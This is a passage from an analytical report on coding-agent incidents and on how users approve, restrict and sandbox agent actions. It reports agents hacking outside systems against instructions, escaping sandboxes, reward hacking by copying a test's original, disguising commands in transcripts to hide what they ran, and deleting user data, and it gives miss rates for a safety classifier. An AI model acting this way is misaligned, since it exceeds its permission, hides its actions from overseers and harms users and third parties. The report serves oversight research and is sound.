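An experiment that OpenAI ran after its own incident offers broader evidence that configuration matters. OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the scaffolding and standing instructions of a commercial product replaced the plain research setup. The result is preliminary. OpenAI does not publish the underlying rates, and it names the product as ChatGPT in some accounts and Codex in others. The result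 also blurs the distinction between configuration and model behavior, because operators configure standing instructions, but these instructions change what the model tries to do without limiting what it can reach.

The Hugging Face case is the strongest evidence that the agents' behaviour, and not just the configuration of their environment, contributes to such incidents. The agents were told to use only the specified weakness in the target program, and METR saw no agent decide that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A false belief about the environment therefore can't excuse them as it might excuse Claude. Some agents with the same access to the same environment declined to take part, so the configuration did not force the others to act as they did.

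OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In one example, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the research model, and so did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. A better sandbox for ExploitGym would have contained this tendency but not removed it.

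Anthropic's first incident is also hard to explain by configuration alone. The open network explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model did stop. It rightly cautions that three incidents with different tasks are not a controlled comparison, and adds that even this model went further than it should have.

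Most of these incidents required failures in both the environment and the agent's behavior. Replit could have protected Lemkin's data with a separate database, and the agent could have obeyed a plain instruction. People who run coding agents can change the agents' permissions but cannot retrain the model, so configuration deserves their attention first, whichever cause mattered more. Model developers have less excuse for stopping at configuration. OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox, but the agents still escaped through previously unknown flaws.

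### Which incidents become public

People learn of an incident when a user complains in public, a victim notices, or a company decides to disclose it. Lemkin and Crane had large audiences and dramatic stories, but a user who loses an afternoon's work probably tells nobody. Anthropic might not have found its incidents if OpenAI had not published first. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

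The accident reports also don't count uneventful sessions, so nobody can tell from them whether an agent deletes a database once in ten thousand sessions or once in ten million, or whether people working without agents do so more often. Anthropic is a rare exception in reporting a total, 141,006 runs, but these were all cybersecurity tests with some safeguards removed, so they are little guide to the risk in everyday work such as editing a shop's spreadsheet. The UK institute's rate of 10 runs in 122 is far higher than Anthropic's, partly because the institute counted unsanctioned actions in general, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations.

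Most of the detail about these incidents comes from the organisation that made the mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards in their commercial products would have caught or blocked much of what happened. They are in the best position to know, but they also sell those products, and outsiders have not repeated the tests. Users don't have that commercial interest, but they have less information. Gupta worked out what had happened to his files from the agent's output, without access to Google's records.

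METR's investigation provides an outside check on part of OpenAI's account, but METR reports several limits. OpenAI defined the period covered, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

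The records may be incomplete, because agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to go further, with independent researchers examining whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR. The review would include access to all the transcripts and some access to the models.

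## Usage data: how often people review, approve and restrict what is run

Companies that run coding agents have records of uneventful sessions, which incident reports leave out. Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code since October 2025, and independent researchers have added surveys and experiments. This evidence shows fairly well how often people approve an agent's requests, but much less about how often they should have refused.

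### What a user can choose

The user of a coding agent can approve each action, approve a class of actions, let the agent run freely inside a sandbox, or switch the restrictions off. For a long time, Claude Code by default read files without asking but asked for approval before most commands and edits. To reduce these prompts, users can click "don't ask again" or write a rule that allows certain commands. With the sandbox on, commands run without a prompt unless they try to reach something outside it. Switching the restrictions off, which Claude Code calls bypassing permissions and some developers call YOLO mode, removes the prompts without adding any other limit.

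Approving a class of actions can permit more than the user realises. A rule that allows every Python command allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or contact a server. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do. NVIDIA's red team rejects such choices for actions that break isolation.

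Claude Code now has a fifth choice, auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, judges each action and handles most approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several paid plans start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

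### What Anthropic's logs show

The figures below come from that post and three earlier posts by Anthropic: *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Finding for Claude Code | Sample and period |
|---|---|
| The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% | Anthropic's internal use; no size or period given |
| Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, this was over 40% | Interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025, up to early 2026 |
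| Users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns after about 10 sessions, and in about 9% with more experience | The same |
| Users approved 93% of prompts | Not given |
| Users approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of plans | Not given; published in August 2026 |
| 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands | June 2026; no size given |
| 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | No size given; apparently June 2026 |
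| 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed | No size given; apparently June 2026 |

The rise from 93% to 97% may not be a real change, because Anthropic doesn't say which users either figure covers. Both figures also exclude any type of command that a user had already approved, since those no longer trigger a prompt.

The settings files show more clearly how far people have loosened the restrictions. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python that have much the same effect. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users. If they are, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limit.

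Experience may explain only part of the difference between new and experienced users. To reach 750 sessions between late September and mid-February, a person had to start about five a day, and people who use the agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the beginning.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is plausible, though most interruptions don't seem to be safety checks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Watching also helps less when the damage is quick, as in the PocketOS accident, where the deletion took nine seconds.

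Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' agents through its public interface. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the oversight figures as upper bounds.

### What an approval rate can't show

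An approval rate of 97% could come from inattentive people or from careful people who receive mostly harmless requests. Suppose that one command in 10,000 would do serious damage (the real rate is unknown). A perfect reviewer who refused only those commands would approve 99.99% of requests, and someone who approved requests without reading them would approve 100%. In practice, nobody could tell the two apart from a log of approvals.

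Users reject plans much more often than single actions, and Anthropic cites this as part of its argument that they must be clicking through prompts by reflex. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem. Neither objection arises when the agent asks to run the tests.

To tell whether people approve requests out of inattention or because the requests are harmless, researchers need to compare how often people approve requests that someone else has judged dangerous with how often they approve harmless ones. It would also help to know how long people looked at each approval prompt, whether they opened the details, and whether they later undid what they had approved. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, so the quickest way to compare the approval rates is to plant some.

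### Planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

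The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

This is good evidence that prompts can fail badly, although it probably exaggerates how badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, and people may read more carefully when their own data could be lost. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. The company also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

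People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending email or spending money, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's counts imply that participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreach.

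The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but some of the differences suggest what makes an approval prompt effective. Yan's participants practised on examples and then saw only 18 requests, written in plain language, whereas a developer may see hundreds, each a line of shell code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 31 in which an uninformative prompt played a part. Prompts usually show the command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Because the paper studied only reported problems, it can't show how often either practice leads to one.

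### How well the classifier does elsewhere

Anthropic's earlier figures for auto mode are less favourable than 89%. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends using the mode in an isolated environment.

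Data from real use support the experiment's result, but more weakly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and people may choose different modes for different work. Neither figure shows how approval prompts compare with no check at all.

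Trajectory Labs, an outside group, tested prompt injection attacks on three recent Claude models. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded with permissions bypassed. This left the classifier almost nothing to stop, so the test adds little evidence about it.

### What developers say they do

Surveys reach users of many products but rely on what people say about themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, most of whom used several agents. The survey covered seven kinds of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet or connected services (36%). Such access is also the most common way for data to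 leave.

Of the developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to files approved several risky kinds of action less often. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

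About 63% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey also said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 20% logged or audited its actions. Many developers who approve quickly will therefore have no record to check afterwards.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 18 interviews and 115 survey responses. About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request "really is exhausting". Yet 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which suggests that some people count skimming as attention.

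About 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent administrator rights. These are stated intentions, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment might have given the same answers.

Neither survey used a representative sample. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and a paid research panel, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because they were completed too fast. The surveys therefore show that approving without reading is common, but their percentages are not precise estimates.

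### Habituation or justified trust?

People respond less to a signal the more often they meet it, which psychologists call habituation. The effect long predates coding agents. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to repeated security warnings. Most permission prompts are in effect false alarms, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which people responded less to alarms after a run of false ones.

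*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in public records of code review. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of changes written by people declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

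Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who simply trusted the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely as before. But they measured comments rather than inspection, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. They did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be reasonable if it had. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews.

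Reviewing a finished change is also easier than judging a command mid-task, and it happens before anyone uses the code. The planted commands are stronger evidence on approval prompts because the right answer was known.

### Why volume matters

If one command in 10,000 does serious damage, as assumed earlier, and commands are independent, the chance that 5,000 in a row are safe is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%. That leaves about a 39% chance of at least one serious event. At 50 commands a day, an agent takes 100 days to reach 5,000, so a person who has used one for a week without trouble has learned very little about this risk.

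The same calculation shows how much review reduces the risk. If a user stopped 13.6% of the damaging commands, as the testers did, the chance of damage would fall only from 39% to 35%. A classifier that stopped 83% would reduce it to about 8%, and one that stopped 89% would reduce it to about 5%.

Real commands are not independent. An agent that is wrong about where it is working may run several damaging commands in one session and then none for months. For the same overall rate of damaging commands, this clustering makes bad sessions less likely but more harmful. The rate must also vary enormously between an agent that draws charts from a copied spreadsheet and one that has credentials for a live database.

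### Do fewer prompts in a sandbox protect people better?

Approval prompts give users some protection. People refuse some harmful actions, and a careful person who sees few, readable prompts may refuse most of them. But prompts are weak as the only defence for someone who sees dozens a day. Warnings that appear every time a developer opens a project are probably no more effective, if Forever Security's remark that everyone clicks "Trust" is even roughly right.

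Anthropic claims that its sandbox improves safety while removing 84% of permission prompts. The sandbox could do this by blocking some harmful actions whatever the user does, and the user may also pay more attention to the prompts that remain.

The first has much better support. A command that cannot reach the user's SSH keys cannot steal them, even if nobody reads the command. In the illustration, a sandbox lowers the number of commands that can do serious damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that somebody has to configure the sandbox correctly. According to Anthropic, that takes upkeep, because each new capability needs its own settings and anything that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has had to revise its own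 designs after failures along permitted egress paths. Commands running in the sandbox can also still change the project's own files.

The second is doubtful. Even early in a session, before fatigue could set in, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. If an 84% cut in prompts kept users at that level all day, they would still approve most of the dangerous requests they saw. The remaining prompts also matter more, since a sandboxed agent mainly requests permission for actions that reach outside the sandbox. A sandbox may also make people less watchful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is sensible only for actions that stay inside the environment.

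Yan's experiment shows that counting prompts can be misleading. One group set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. Their prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved most of what they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The rules were not backed by a sandbox, so nothing else could stop an action once the user had allowed it.

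Nobody has published the equivalent test for a sandbox. It would randomly assign similar developers to work with or without one, plant the same harmful actions in both groups' work, and count how many took effect. The 84% figure measures interruptions. Anthropic's posts don't include the share of users who have turned the sandbox on.
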